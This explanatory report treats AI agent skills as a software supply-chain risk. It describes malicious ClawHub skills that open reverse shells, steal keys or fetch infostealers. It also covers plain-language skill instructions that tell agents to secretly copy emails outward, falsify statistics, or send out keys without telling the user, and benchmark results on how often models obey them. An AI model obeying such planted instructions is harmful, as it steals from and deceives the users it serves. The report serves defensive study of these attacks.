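# Malicious and Low-Quality AI Agent Skills as a Software Supply-Chain Risk

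## What an agent skill is and how it reaches a user

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with some program code, that tells an AI agent how to do a particular task. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and use online services on a person's behalf. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025, and makers of other agents soon adopted the format. People now exchange skills through public websites where almost anyone can publish, and the person installing a skill may know its author only by a username. Some of these skills steal passwords or carry tools for breaking into networks. Many more contain mistakes that an outsider could exploit. Programmers have had a similar problem for years with code downloaded from strangers, but a skill also contains plain-language instructions that agents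 follow.

### What is in the folder

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) likens building a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. Suppose a small firm wants its agent to prepare travel expense claims. The agent can already read a receipt and add up numbers. It has no way of knowing that this firm never pays for the hotel minibar, or what it allows per day in Portugal. Somebody writes that down once, in a folder like this invented one:

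```
travel-expenses/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── convert_and_total.py
├── references/
│   └── daily-allowances.md
└── assets/
    └── claim-form.xlsx
```

Only SKILL.md is compulsory. It is a text file that opens with a few labelled fields, the metadata, and continues with the instructions:

```
---
name: travel-expenses
description: Turns receipts from a business trip into an expense
  claim. Use when the user mentions receipts or reimbursement.
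---
1. Read every receipt in the folder the user names.
2. Leave out minibar charges.
3. For trips abroad, check references/daily-allowances.md.
4. Run scripts/convert_and_total.py to convert and add the amounts.
5. Fill in assets/claim-form.xlsx and show it to the user.
```

The Agent Skills *Specification*, the public document that defines the format, requires only the two fields shown here, a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Four optional fields cover the licence, technical requirements, extra metadata and a list of pre-approved tools. The author may write anything below the fields. Scripts are commonly in Python, Bash or JavaScript, but many skills need none, so people who do not program can also write skills. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* mentions product managers and analysts among the authors.

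### How an agent loads a skill

A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The full instructions for fifty skills would crowd out the user's request, so agents load skills in stages, a design Anthropic calls progressive disclosure.

When a session starts, the agent program searches certain folders for SKILL.md files and gives the model only the name and description from each. This takes up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). The model has not yet seen anything else in the travel-expenses folder.

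The user then writes that the receipts from Lisbon are in the downloads folder and asks for help getting the money back. The model compares this request with the skill descriptions it has. According to the Agent Skills developer guide, most agents rely on the model's judgement here rather than a fixed list of trigger words, although a user can usually call a skill by name as well. The model therefore decides what to load using the same descriptions that people use to decide what to install.

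After the agent picks travel-expenses, it reads the whole of SKILL.md into its context. The specification recommends keeping this text below 5,000 tokens and 500 lines. The instructions then share the context window with the user's request, and they tend to stay there. In long sessions, agent programs cut or summarise older text to make room. The developers' guide advises keeping skill instructions intact, because an agent that loses them halfway gets worse at the task without any visible error.

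The agent opens other files last, and only if the task calls for them. Lisbon is abroad for this firm, so the agent opens the allowances file, which it would not need for a domestic trip. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Agent Skills*, Claude runs a script from the command line and receives only its output, while the code never enters the context window. This saves tokens and gives the same result every time, but it also means that an agent can run a program it has not read. An agent can open the script first, but the normal sequence does not include that step.

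*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for auditing skills, treats this separation between description and script as a basic weakness. The agent reasons from the description, but the script carries out the task, so a mismatch between them is "virtually imperceptible to both the user and the agent". This slightly overstates the problem for users, since anyone can open the file and look, but it is accurate when nobody does.

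### What an installed skill can reach

Installing a skill usually means copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. The folder adds no security boundary. A skill works through the agent, so it inherits the agent's permissions.

How much this covers depends on the agent. It covers a great deal in OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that the assistant can execute any shell command (a text instruction to the computer), read and write files, use network services and send messages to anyone through channels the user has connected. In the default single-user set-up, it runs commands without asking for approval, which OpenClaw defends as intentional. Snyk (2026), a software-security company, also lists access to the passwords and keys in settings files, and a memory that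 carries over between sessions.

Some of those keys are there because a skill needs them. For example, an image-making skill may require an API key, a password that lets a program use an online service. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, OpenClaw places such a key in the environment of the agent's process for the length of a run. That environment belongs to the whole process, so the key is not confined to one skill.

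The expenses script needs only a few receipts and a form, but on an agent with these powers it could also read the rest of the user's documents. The skill format has no field to forbid this. Its only permissions field, which is still experimental, instead lists tools the skill may use without further approval, and the skill's author fills it in.

The same skill can be far less dangerous in one environment than in another. On Anthropic's API, skills run in a container with no network access and cannot install more software. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Anthropic advises users to treat a skill like software they are about to install. It also advises them to use only skills they wrote themselves or got from Anthropic, which few people browsing a public marketplace can be doing.

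A tool on a separate server has much less access to the user's computer than a skill does. In function calling, an application offers the model a fixed list of operations with defined inputs, and the code behind them runs on the server side. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, extends this to servers that other parties run. If the currency conversion in the example ran on such a server, the agent would send amounts and get amounts back. A dishonest operator could return false figures or put a hostile instruction in the reply, but could not open the user's files directly. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious skills on public sites, contrasts MCP code, which runs on separately administered servers, with skills, which execute locally with the user's privileges. This contrast is a bit too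 simple, because people also run MCP servers on their own machines and then lose the protection of a separate server.

Users rarely see any of this when they click or type "install". *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what people approve and what a skill does. Users accept the whole skill based on its description, and it may then read files and open connections without further approval. An agent can ask before each action, but people stop considering the requests when there are too many.

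### Where skills come from

Anthropic released skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. The programmer Willison (2025) noted on his blog the next day that the standard's homepage already listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among its adopters, but not OpenAI. On 20 December he added that the logo of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now appeared there too. A folder written for one agent can therefore work in many others, which is as useful to people who write malicious skills as it is to everyone else.

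The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw during the same months. He published the first version under another name in November 2025, and it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It follows the open format and has its own marketplace, ClawHub.

ClawHub stores the skill files itself. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* describes the site as open by default, so anyone may upload a skill if their GitHub account is old enough. In February 2026, Snyk put the minimum age at one week. Users can install a skill with one command and update all their skills with another. Each publication creates a version record that nobody can alter afterwards, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. The listing shows the skill's files, download counts and the results of automated security checks. Fixed versions make it possible to pin an installation to the exact version that was reviewed, so that it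 does not receive later changes.

Other sites list skills without hosting them. The web-hosting company Vercel runs skills.sh, which its *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* describes as "a leaderboard, not a registry". Skill authors keep their work in their own GitHub repositories, the public folders where programmers store code. Once people install a skill with Vercel's tool, it appears on the site, ranked by number of installations. The community sites skills.rest and skillsmp.com build their catalogues by crawling public repositories, and together they listed more than 98,000 skills by January 2026. Liu, Chen and colleagues found no central vetting at either. Vercel's *About skills.sh* reports routine audits by outside firms but says the company cannot guarantee the quality or security of every skill.

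This difference in storage matters when a skill needs to be removed. ClawHub can withdraw a file that it holds. An index can drop a skill from its listings, but the original stays in its author's repository, where people can still install it directly and the author can change it at any time. From here on, "marketplace" refers to both hosts and indexes.

Skills can also reach users without a marketplace. OpenClaw can install one from a code repository or a local folder. A programmer who copies someone else's project may also load its skills, because many agents search the project folder for them when a session starts. By convention, a skill in the project takes precedence over one of the same name that the user installed personally. The developers' guide suggests loading project skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted, because a newly copied repository could otherwise add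 instructions to the agent's context without the user's knowledge.

### Skills compared with code packages

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker plants a harmful component where people look for useful ones, or tampers with a component they already trust, and the victims install it themselves. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls ClawHub a critical link in such a supply chain.

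Programmers know this kind of attack from npm and PyPI, the public registries of JavaScript and Python packages. Most of what happened there can also happen with skills. Attackers can give a skill a name that resembles a popular one, or take over an honest author's account. A code package can run a script when it is installed, and Snyk points out that a skill does the same with a "Setup" section, whose instructions the agent follows.

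An npm package runs with the full rights of whoever installs it, so Snyk is wrong about npm when it also argues that skills are worse because traditional packages run in isolation. Liu, Wang and colleagues identify differences other than isolation in their comparison, which is simplified here.

| | Browser extension | npm package | MCP server | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for its code | Restricted | Full | Full | Full |
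| When it loads | During use | At installation | During use | During use |
| Vetting | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy | None | None | Varies | High |
| Where attacks can enter | Web pages, network | Build process | Files, network, language model | Files, network, language model |

The differences in the last two rows matter most. A programmer decides where a package's code goes and what calls it, but the model decides when and how to use a skill, in the middle of a task, when the user may not be watching. An attack can also be written in ordinary English instead of code. For example, SKILL.md could instruct the agent to include the contents of a certain file in its next message, and a program that searches for dangerous commands would miss it.

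Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that an agent reads as data or documentation but obeys as an instruction. An agent should not obey such text in a web page or an email, but a skill is written to be obeyed, which is why Vercel writes that "Skills are prompt injections by design." Reviewers therefore cannot identify bad skills by checking whether they contain instructions. Vercel's reviewers ask whether a user can read the skill and understand what it will do. Skills written in plain language are easier to check this way, since someone who cannot follow a thousand lines of JavaScript may well notice that an expenses skill requires the password to the company's bank account.

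### Malicious, vulnerable and dual-use skills

A malicious skill is designed to act against the person who installs it or a third party. Liu, Chen and colleagues call a skill malicious only when they find both harmful behaviour, such as collecting passwords or fetching and running outside code, and signs that the author intended it. A malicious skill may deliver an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them out. The attacker may also want persistence, a change that keeps their access or influence in place after the original program has ended or the user has removed it. Agents offer an unusual place for such a change because many load standing instruction files, with names like AGENTS.md, SOUL.md or MEMORY.md, in every session. The body of a SKILL.md loads only when a task calls for it.

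A vulnerable skill has a flaw that someone else could exploit, though its author meant no harm. Suppose the travel-expenses skill told the agent to read the day's exchange rates from a public web page. Whoever controlled that page could add a prompt injection, and the agent might obey it. Snyk describes attacks of this kind and also counts simpler mistakes, such as authors leaving their own keys in the published files.

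Dual-use skills have openly offensive functions. One might automate credential dumping, the extraction of passwords, password hashes (scrambled stored forms of passwords) or login tickets from a computer. Another might help with lateral movement, the use of access to one computer to reach others on the same network. Criminals use these techniques, but so do security testers whom companies hire to attack their own systems. Automated checks struggle with these skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues found suspicious patterns in 67.4 per cent of security-testing skills, the highest rate for any type, but warned that the figure mixes the normal functions of such tools with real flaws. Reading the skill more closely helps only so far, because its use is legitimate only if the target computer's owner consents, and the skill's folder does not contain that information.

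## How instructions and scripts in a skill cause harm

Someone who published a hostile copy of the travel-expenses skill could harm its users in three ways. They could add a few lines to the conversion script in the skill's folder, so that it copied the user's saved passwords to an outside server while still adding up the receipts correctly. They could leave the script alone and keep the hostile code outside the folder, by adding a "setup" step at the top of SKILL.md that told people to download a currency tool that was really malware. Or they could add an instruction to email a copy of every claim to an address outside the firm, which needs no hostile code because the agent can already send email.

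Researchers have found published skills of each kind, and most of them did the job they advertised as well.

### Hostile code in a bundled script

VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs, describes a ClawHub skill named better-polymarket in its post *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026). The skill correctly looked up the odds on a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. Its main script had more than 460 lines of working Python that used the market's real data service and formatted the prices.

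The author had hidden the malicious code in a function whose name suggested routine setup. The script called that function before it checked what the agent had asked for, so even opening the script's help message would have triggered it. The function contacted the attacker's server and received a command that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that gives the attacker a live command line. The attacker could then browse files, install software and try to reach other machines on the network, and the connection could stay open after the agent had finished its task. VirusTotal calls this back door persistent, which slightly overstates it, since by its own account the access lasts only while the process runs and the connection holds. However, an attacker with a live command line can soon set up longer-lasting access.

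Another skill, rankaj, presented itself as a weather data fetcher, and it did show users real forecasts from a public weather service. Its script also read the .env file, a settings file where OpenClaw users typically keep the keys to their language-model accounts and other services, and sent the contents to an outside address along with the weather data. A weather skill has to use the network, so the traffic looked ordinary. Whoever received the keys could immediately spend the user's paid AI credit and get into any other account whose keys were in the file.

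Unit 42 reports a related group of skills from early 2026 whose names suggested cryptocurrency betting tools. The skills sent the private keys to users' wallets to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram. Anyone with a wallet's private key can spend everything in it, and no bank can reverse the payment.

A skill can bundle a compiled program instead of a readable script. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) relays findings by the company AIR Security on hostile copies of popular coding skills, each of which contained a Windows program. The program was the genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, renamed but still carrying its maker's valid digital signature. When it started, it loaded the attacker's code from a file in the same folder, and that code installed the MopsStealer malware. One of the hostile skills ran the program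 at installation, before the agent had used the skill.

Since an agent normally receives only a script's output, the model using better-polymarket may have received only a list of odds. If so, training it to spot hostile instructions would not have helped, because the output contained none.

### A setup step that fetches malware

The best-known case of a hostile setup step is "Yahoo Finance", a ClawHub skill that VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) analyzed in early February. It was one of hundreds of skills from a single publisher, hightower6eu. To users, it looked like a market data tool whose documentation listed something to install first. Legitimate software often has such a step, and people have learned to follow it without much thought.

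The documentation told Windows users to download an archive from a GitHub account and run the program inside. Several antivirus makers classify that program as a trojan, a hostile program disguised as a useful one. The documentation directed Mac users to a text-sharing site that held an encoded script. The script downloaded a variant of AMOS (Atomic macOS Stealer), a widely known infostealer, from a remote server. AMOS runs in the background and steals data, including browser cookies. Websites use these cookies to recognise users who have already logged in, so a thief who copies them may not need the password.

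Either the user or the agent can carry out a step like this. If the user pastes the command, the agent has only passed on the documentation, although people may trust a step more when their own assistant presents it. An agent that can run commands without approval, as OpenClaw can by default, may complete the installation alone.

Attackers kept using this method after it was first publicized. In May 2026 Unit 42 found two new skills aimed at users of TradingView, a website for following market prices. Both claimed to be assistants for Mac users, and neither would work until someone had completed a prerequisite. The prerequisite led to an outside page with a command that downloaded a Mac infostealer when run. Unit 42 considers the delivery method identical in structure to that of ClawHavoc, the campaign that researchers had exposed in February, although the attackers had changed the server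 and the malware. One of the original AMOS servers was still in use more than three months after its exposure.

Longer chains make the harm harder to trace back to the skill. *Security in AI agent platforms*, by the Slovak security company ESET, describes a group of "debugging helper" skills that tried to open reverse shells to addresses on the local network. On its own, this suggested a laboratory test, since no outside attacker would have received the connection. But the skills also downloaded and ran scripts that led to the theft of SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other computers, and the installation of a coinminer, a program that uses the victim's machine to earn cryptocurrency. ESET concludes that the malicious intent of a benign-looking skill may appear "two, three, or more stages downstream". A careful reader could therefore check the whole folder and follow the first link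 without finding anything wrong.

A setup step can also cause harm without downloading malware. The skill evilweather, another of VirusTotal's February cases, offered a one-line command for trying it out. The command displayed the weather in London, then added the attacker's key to the list of SSH keys that the computer accepts for its administrator account. It hid any error from this second step, so the user saw only the weather, whether or not the key was added.

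An attacker whose key is on that list can log in later without the agent or the skill, and deleting the skill does not remove the key. The attack works only if the agent is running with administrator rights, which is common when people run it inside a container (a partly isolated environment on a computer). The machine must also accept SSH logins and be reachable from outside, and many small containers do neither. VirusTotal calls evilweather a proof of concept but regards its intent as unambiguous. The February posts describe what each skill was built to do but not how many people ran it.

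### Instructions that the agent carries out itself

By October 2026, VirusTotal had found 6,637 malicious skills among 35,878 submitted to the service, according to its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). About 4,100 of the malicious skills (62 per cent) contained no malicious code, and the attack consisted of ordinary sentences in the documentation.

One malicious skill, which helped with sales emails, told the agent to send a blind copy of every message, with the user's research spreadsheet attached, to an outside address. The user would have seen their emails go out as planned. A second skill looked up World Health Organization statistics and told the agent to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero, whatever the data showed. Four copies of a skill for configuring online services told the agent to send all the keys it could find to an outside website.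 They described this as a routine security check and told the agent not to mention the website to the user. The result is the same as with rankaj, the weather fetcher that sent out stored secrets, but here the agent collects the keys and there is no script to inspect.

In 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills (1.4 per cent), including the three examples just given, the author hid the instruction from human readers. In most of the others, according to VirusTotal, a person who opened the files could see the instruction or code, even if the author had written it to look routine.

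The 62 per cent probably covers more than instructions of this kind. The "Yahoo Finance" skill also had almost no code in its folder, because its documentation sent people elsewhere for the malware, and such a skill would presumably count as having no malicious code. VirusTotal does not say how many of the 4,100 worked that way and how many relied on the agent alone. The totals also describe what people submitted for checking rather than what a marketplace offers.

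The agent already has the user's permission to send email, recommend a product or make a payment, so an attacker can use a skill to redirect these actions without breaking into anything. Two cases from Unit 42's 2026 investigation of ClawHub show how an attacker can make money this way.

The money-radar skill offered comparisons of foreign brokers, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, the agent first had to fetch a list of about 60 products from an outside website. Every product came with a referral link, which earns a commission for whoever supplied it, and SKILL.md required the agent to use that link every time. A user who asked which broker to choose received what looked like considered advice from their own assistant. The publisher could change what installed copies recommended at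 any time by editing the list, without updating the skill.

Referral links are common on comparison websites, where visitors can guess that the site earns money from its recommendations, but people asking their own agent have little reason to suspect this. Some users may still have ended up with a decent broker. Unit 42 also notes that the website supplying the list had appeared in earlier attacks that tamper with the text people copy and paste.

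The letssendit skill instructed agents to pay SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, into a wallet the operator controlled. The pooled money was for launching a meme token, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy the token at its lowest price before passing any on to them. The token then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. As the price rose, the operator could sell and leave later buyers with the losses.

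This is an old fraud, the pump-and-dump, carried out through AI agents. Its victims would include people who had never installed a skill. Unit 42 doesn't report how many agents joined or how much money people lost, so the case is better evidence of how the scheme works than of how much harm it did. OpenClaw deleted both skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### Why conventional antivirus misses these skills

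A conventional antivirus program judges a file mainly by comparing it with patterns from known malware or by running it in a sealed test environment and watching what happens. Neither method works well on a SKILL.md file. An instruction to send a blind copy of an email matches no malware pattern, and opening the file in a test environment does nothing because the text has no effect until an agent reads it.

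This is why no antivirus engine flagged the "Yahoo Finance" skill, although 16 of them recognised the AMOS program it ultimately led to. VirusTotal wrote, "The malware is the workflow." Antivirus software on the user's computer may still stop an attack that relies on a setup step, since a hostile program eventually reaches that computer. But the software has to recognise the program before it runs, and the attackers behind the TradingView skills had already switched to a different infostealer.

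It gets no such chance with the sales-email skill, because no hostile program arrives. The agent sends the blind copy through the user's own account, as it sends every other email. Some companies archive their sales emails this way, so whether this is theft depends on who owns the outside address and whether the user agreed to the copying.

Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* similarly argues that static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, were built for code alone, while skills mix code with prompts and configuration. In February, VirusTotal addressed this problem by having Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, read the whole skill and summarise what it would actually do.

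### When the model refuses and when it obeys

An attack written in plain language fails if the model declines to follow it. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences against prompt injection help less with skills, because the model is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. It has to tell good instructions from bad ones, often for a system it knows only through the skill.

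To test how well models manage this, they planted hostile instructions in 23 otherwise ordinary skills, gave agents normal jobs that called for those skills, and recorded whether the agents completed the jobs and whether they also carried out the hostile instructions. The tests covered 202 combinations of a job and a planted instruction. In 76 of them, the instruction was one no agent should ever follow, such as deleting the file system, sending phishing emails to all the user's contacts, or encrypting the user's documents and sending the password to the attacker.

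The models differed widely in how often they obeyed these openly harmful instructions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in 8.5 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 15.9 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 18.3 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed in 62.2 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in 68.3 per cent. Size does not explain the order, since Haiku is the smallest of the Claude models and obeyed least often. GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version of GPT-5.2, obeyed more than twice as often as GPT-5.2.

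A single run also understates what an attacker can achieve. When the researchers tried each of 36 harmful instructions in five places in the skill file, GPT-5.2 followed 38.9 per cent of them at least once. This figure is not exactly comparable with the 18.3 per cent because the set of instructions was partly different, but an instruction's position clearly mattered. Changing the user's request made little difference.

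The other 126 combinations used instructions that could be harmless in the right setting. In one example, a skill for making presentations told the agent to upload a backup of every edited file to a "central server", which some firms would want. Without further guidance, the models obeyed such instructions in 41 to 79 per cent of cases. Counting all of these as failures would be harsh, because the agent had no information about whether the server belonged to the firm.

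The researchers therefore added a security rule to the agent's system prompt, the background instructions that apply to a whole session. When the rule forbade the action, the average rate at which three of the models still carried it out fell from 46.8 to 26.1 per cent. If the attacker could also add one sentence to the skill's description, the rate under the same rule rose to 43.7 per cent. Agents load descriptions before the user has asked for anything, which may explain the sentence's influence. When the rule instead permitted the action, most models became more willing to carry it out, as they should. The Claude models did not, which would inconvenience a firm that wanted its backups.

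Attacks succeeded more often through scripts than through written instructions. Agents carried out ambiguous actions in 71.8 per cent of cases when a script contained them, against 53.8 per cent when the SKILL.md spelled them out. For openly harmful actions, the rates were 62.8 and 53.7 per cent. Agents often ran the script without checking it first.

*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in June against more carefully made attacks. A coding agent altered real skills so that the hostile part fitted in with the skill's normal work, and revised that part if it looked suspicious. The attacks covered twelve kinds of harm, including sending out data, planting false figures, weakening access controls and deleting evidence. After each run, a program checked whether the harm had actually happened in the test environment. The table gives the results for 687 attacks in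 which the hostile content stayed the same throughout; another 192 involved skills that change themselves.

| Agent program and model | Attack succeeded (%) | Succeeded when the agent used the hostile file (%) | Agent refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 90.7 | 2.8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 85.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8 | 81.7 | 0.6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9 | 68.4 | 5.8 |
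| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 62.6 | 25.3 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0 | 62.9 | 3.2 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4 | 41.3 | 37.8 |

Much of the apparent safety in the first column is due to luck. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately stopped almost none of the attacks, and many failed only because it never opened or ran the hostile file. Ning and colleagues conclude from this that as agents get better at using skills, more attacks will succeed unless the agents also become more cautious.

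Opus 4.7 refused most often. It completed 61.4 per cent of its tasks with clean skills but 47.6 per cent with hostile ones, partly because an agent that rejects a suspicious skill also loses the useful parts. Sonnet 4.6 completed 45 per cent in both conditions. Across six of the agents, the user's own task also succeeded in 48.1 per cent of the runs where the attack succeeded. A correct result is therefore poor evidence that a skill is safe, as the better-polymarket case illustrates.

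Agents also resisted more when an attack openly sent data to an outside address. They were much less careful with helper scripts, which they usually ran without reading, even though the same models might have recognised the same aim if it had been stated in SKILL.md. Training against prompt injection seems to have made agents more suspicious of text without much reducing their trust in code.

Ning and colleagues also tested a general warning in the system prompt that skills might contain malicious content. They used a selection of attacks that had usually succeeded before, and nearly all the agents still fell for more than 70 per cent of them. The rule in *Skill-Inject* that forbade a particular action appears to have worked better, but the two tests used different models and attacks, so the comparison is inconclusive.

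Both groups wrote their own attacks rather than taking them from ClawHub, and AI companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are more useful for comparing kinds of attack than for estimating the danger to somebody installing a skill today. Among the ClawHub cases, the "Yahoo Finance" setup step is closest to the openly harmful instructions in *Skill-Inject*, some of which told the agent to download and run a remote script. A cautious model might well have refused that step but could still have run the better-polymarket script, because all it had to do was ask for the odds.

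## How malicious skills get published, found and changed after review

To do harm with a hostile copy of the travel-expenses skill, its author has to publish it and get people or their agents to notice and install it. The author may still be able to change it after that, when any review is usually over.

### Publishing on ClawHub

According to Snyk, nobody reviewed skills before they appeared on ClawHub in early 2026. ClawHub's one-week minimum age for GitHub accounts inconveniences anyone who wants a new account for every upload, but it does not limit how much an account can publish once it is a week old.

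VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills, including the fake "Yahoo Finance" tool, to a single publisher account, hightower6eu.

At about the same time, Koi Security (2026), a company that looks for malicious software in marketplaces, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had been using an OpenClaw agent for security work, and the agent regularly installed new skills from the site. He had the agent help with the audit and checked every finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, of which 335 used nearly identical methods and appeared to come from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

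Each ClawHavoc skill relied on a setup step like the one in "Yahoo Finance", and only the disguise varied.

| What the skill claimed to be | Number of skills |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallet or tracker | 111 |
| YouTube summariser or downloader | 57 |
| Finance or social-media trends tool | 51 |
| Betting tool for the prediction market Polymarket | 34 |
| ClawHub's own software, often misspelled | 29 |
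| Automatic updater | 28 |
| Connection to Google's email, calendar and documents | 17 |
| Ethereum fee tracker | 15 |
| Finder of lost Bitcoin | 3 |

These rows add up to 345, ten more than Koi's total for the campaign, so a few skills probably appear twice. Cryptocurrency owners were the main target, but the YouTube tools could have appealed to almost anyone.

The names on Koi's list suggest that a program created many of the listings. The list contains 24 skills named "yahoo-finance" followed by five random characters, and dozens of YouTube and wallet tools named the same way. With so many copies, the attackers could lose several and still have others listed in the same category.

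VirusTotal counted 314 skills and Koi counted 335 because VirusTotal grouped them by publisher and Koi by method. The two sets presumably overlap heavily, since both include fake Yahoo Finance tools with the same kind of setup step. Which skills belong to the campaign is also a matter of judgement. Koi left out three fake trading skills because they required a different program, although their Mac version downloaded its malware from the same server as the ClawHavoc skills.

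Later totals are much larger. On 16 February, Koi reported 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. That total covers every malicious skill Koi had found, including those unrelated to ClawHavoc. The campaign had also grown. It had spread to every category on the site, and Koi had found about 25 new kinds of disguise, including fake security scanners. But Koi was also searching a marketplace nearly four times as big as before.

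Totals also depend on how malicious skills are counted. When an attacker republishes the same malicious skill under a new name or author, Snyk counts it again, so its total can rise when a marketplace removes skills and the attacker puts them back. Other early counts differed in scope. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub together for the six days to 1 February. Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft* reports that the security company Bitdefender linked 199 fake skills to one user.

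Koi says one researcher and one agent audited the entire marketplace in about two days, which makes its argument that manual review cannot keep up with more than 2,000 skills less convincing. Reviewing every later upload with the same care would take more work, but 335 skills with nearly the same documentation should not have been hard to spot once someone had found the first.

Unlike ClawHub, catalogues that crawl GitHub have no upload step where a skill could be checked, so an attacker can get into them without submitting anything. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes an operation with about 7,600 malicious repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. These appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues, in a wave that peaked in April 2026.

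### Getting people and agents to choose the skill

A hostile skill also has to stand out among thousands of others. One way is to borrow a name that people already trust.

Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that on 2 February 2026 a Snyk researcher found a malicious skill called "clawhub". Its listing showed 7,743 downloads. The ClawHub marketplace has an official program for managing skills, and users could easily have mistaken the skill for it because the listing used the marketplace's name. ClawHub removed the skill the next day, but later that day another Snyk researcher found that the attacker had returned with a new name.

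The attacker still had all the files, so the removal took away little more than the old listing and its download count. Koi found 29 skills with names close to ClawHub's, including "clawhubb" and "cllawhub". Registering near-misses of a known name is called typosquatting, and it has long been common on npm and PyPI. It relies on people who type carelessly or read quickly. But the skill that Snyk found first had no spelling mistake, because ClawHub had let a stranger use its exact name.

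Attackers can also copy a skill and present the copy as an improvement. The fake coding skills that installed MopsStealer were part of the TrojanPony campaign, which the security company AIR exposed in late November 2026. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) dates the campaign's start to July and lists ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills among the copied skills. The attackers advertised their copies as "enhanced" and kept the original functions, so users had reason to prefer the copies and little reason to suspect them afterwards.

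Five of the TrojanPony repositories had 2,482 GitHub stars between them, a number AIR suspects the attackers had inflated. Download counts can be even easier to fake. The blog ClawSouls describes an early experiment in which the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless skill on ClawHub and inflated its download count. The site's counter accepted unlimited requests from one person, without a login. The count passed 4,000 and the skill reached first place. Within eight hours, 16 developers in seven countries had run it.

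Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports a similar flaw in ClawHub that let anyone raise a skill's download count and push it to the top of its category. Orca Security's researchers used the same approach to give their own test skill several thousand installs on a marketplace for coding agents. On these sites, one person with a short program could produce the high counts that people tend to read as evidence that many others have tried a skill without trouble.

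Silverfort warns that agents may choose skills this way too. When a user asks an agent to find a suitable skill, the agent has little information beyond each skill's name, description and ranking. A skill's author writes the name and description, and could also set the ranking by exploiting a flaw like these.

A skill's description can attract agents without being obviously false. Suppose the description of the hostile travel-expenses skill listed receipts, invoices, bills, bank statements and "any question about money". It would match more searches than an honest description, and after installation the agent would load the skill for more tasks. Names can have a similar effect. ClawHavoc's "youtube-summarize-pro" and "solana-wallet-tracker" resemble what a person would type into a search box or ask an agent for. It is unclear how many of the installations were chosen by agents on their own.

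### When a trusted name leads to someone else's files

Installing skills only from authors the user recognises helps against ClawHavoc, but it assumes that the name still leads to the same author.

On the marketplace that Orca tested, a newly installed skill could replace another of the same name without alerting the user. For example, an employee who already had their firm's "travel-expenses" skill could install an outsider's skill with that name and unknowingly replace the firm's version. The agent would then use the outsider's skill instead.

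Attackers can also take over skills whose owners have renamed their GitHub accounts. Catalogues that do not store files link to a repository using its owner's username. If the owner changes that username, GitHub redirects the old link to the new address, but the old username becomes available. Someone else can then claim it and create a repository with the old name, and all later downloads will come from that repository. CraftedSignal (2026) summarises research that found 121 skills linked to seven repositories that could be taken over this way. The most popular of these skills had been downloaded more than 2,000 times.

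That is a tiny fraction of the 238,180 skills that the same research examined. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* gives much higher figures for repository takeovers, with 925 skills and 134,000 agents affected. The number of agents is AIR's own estimate, and AIR sells a managed marketplace that competes with public ones. One abandoned username can still affect many skills, because a single repository often holds a whole collection.

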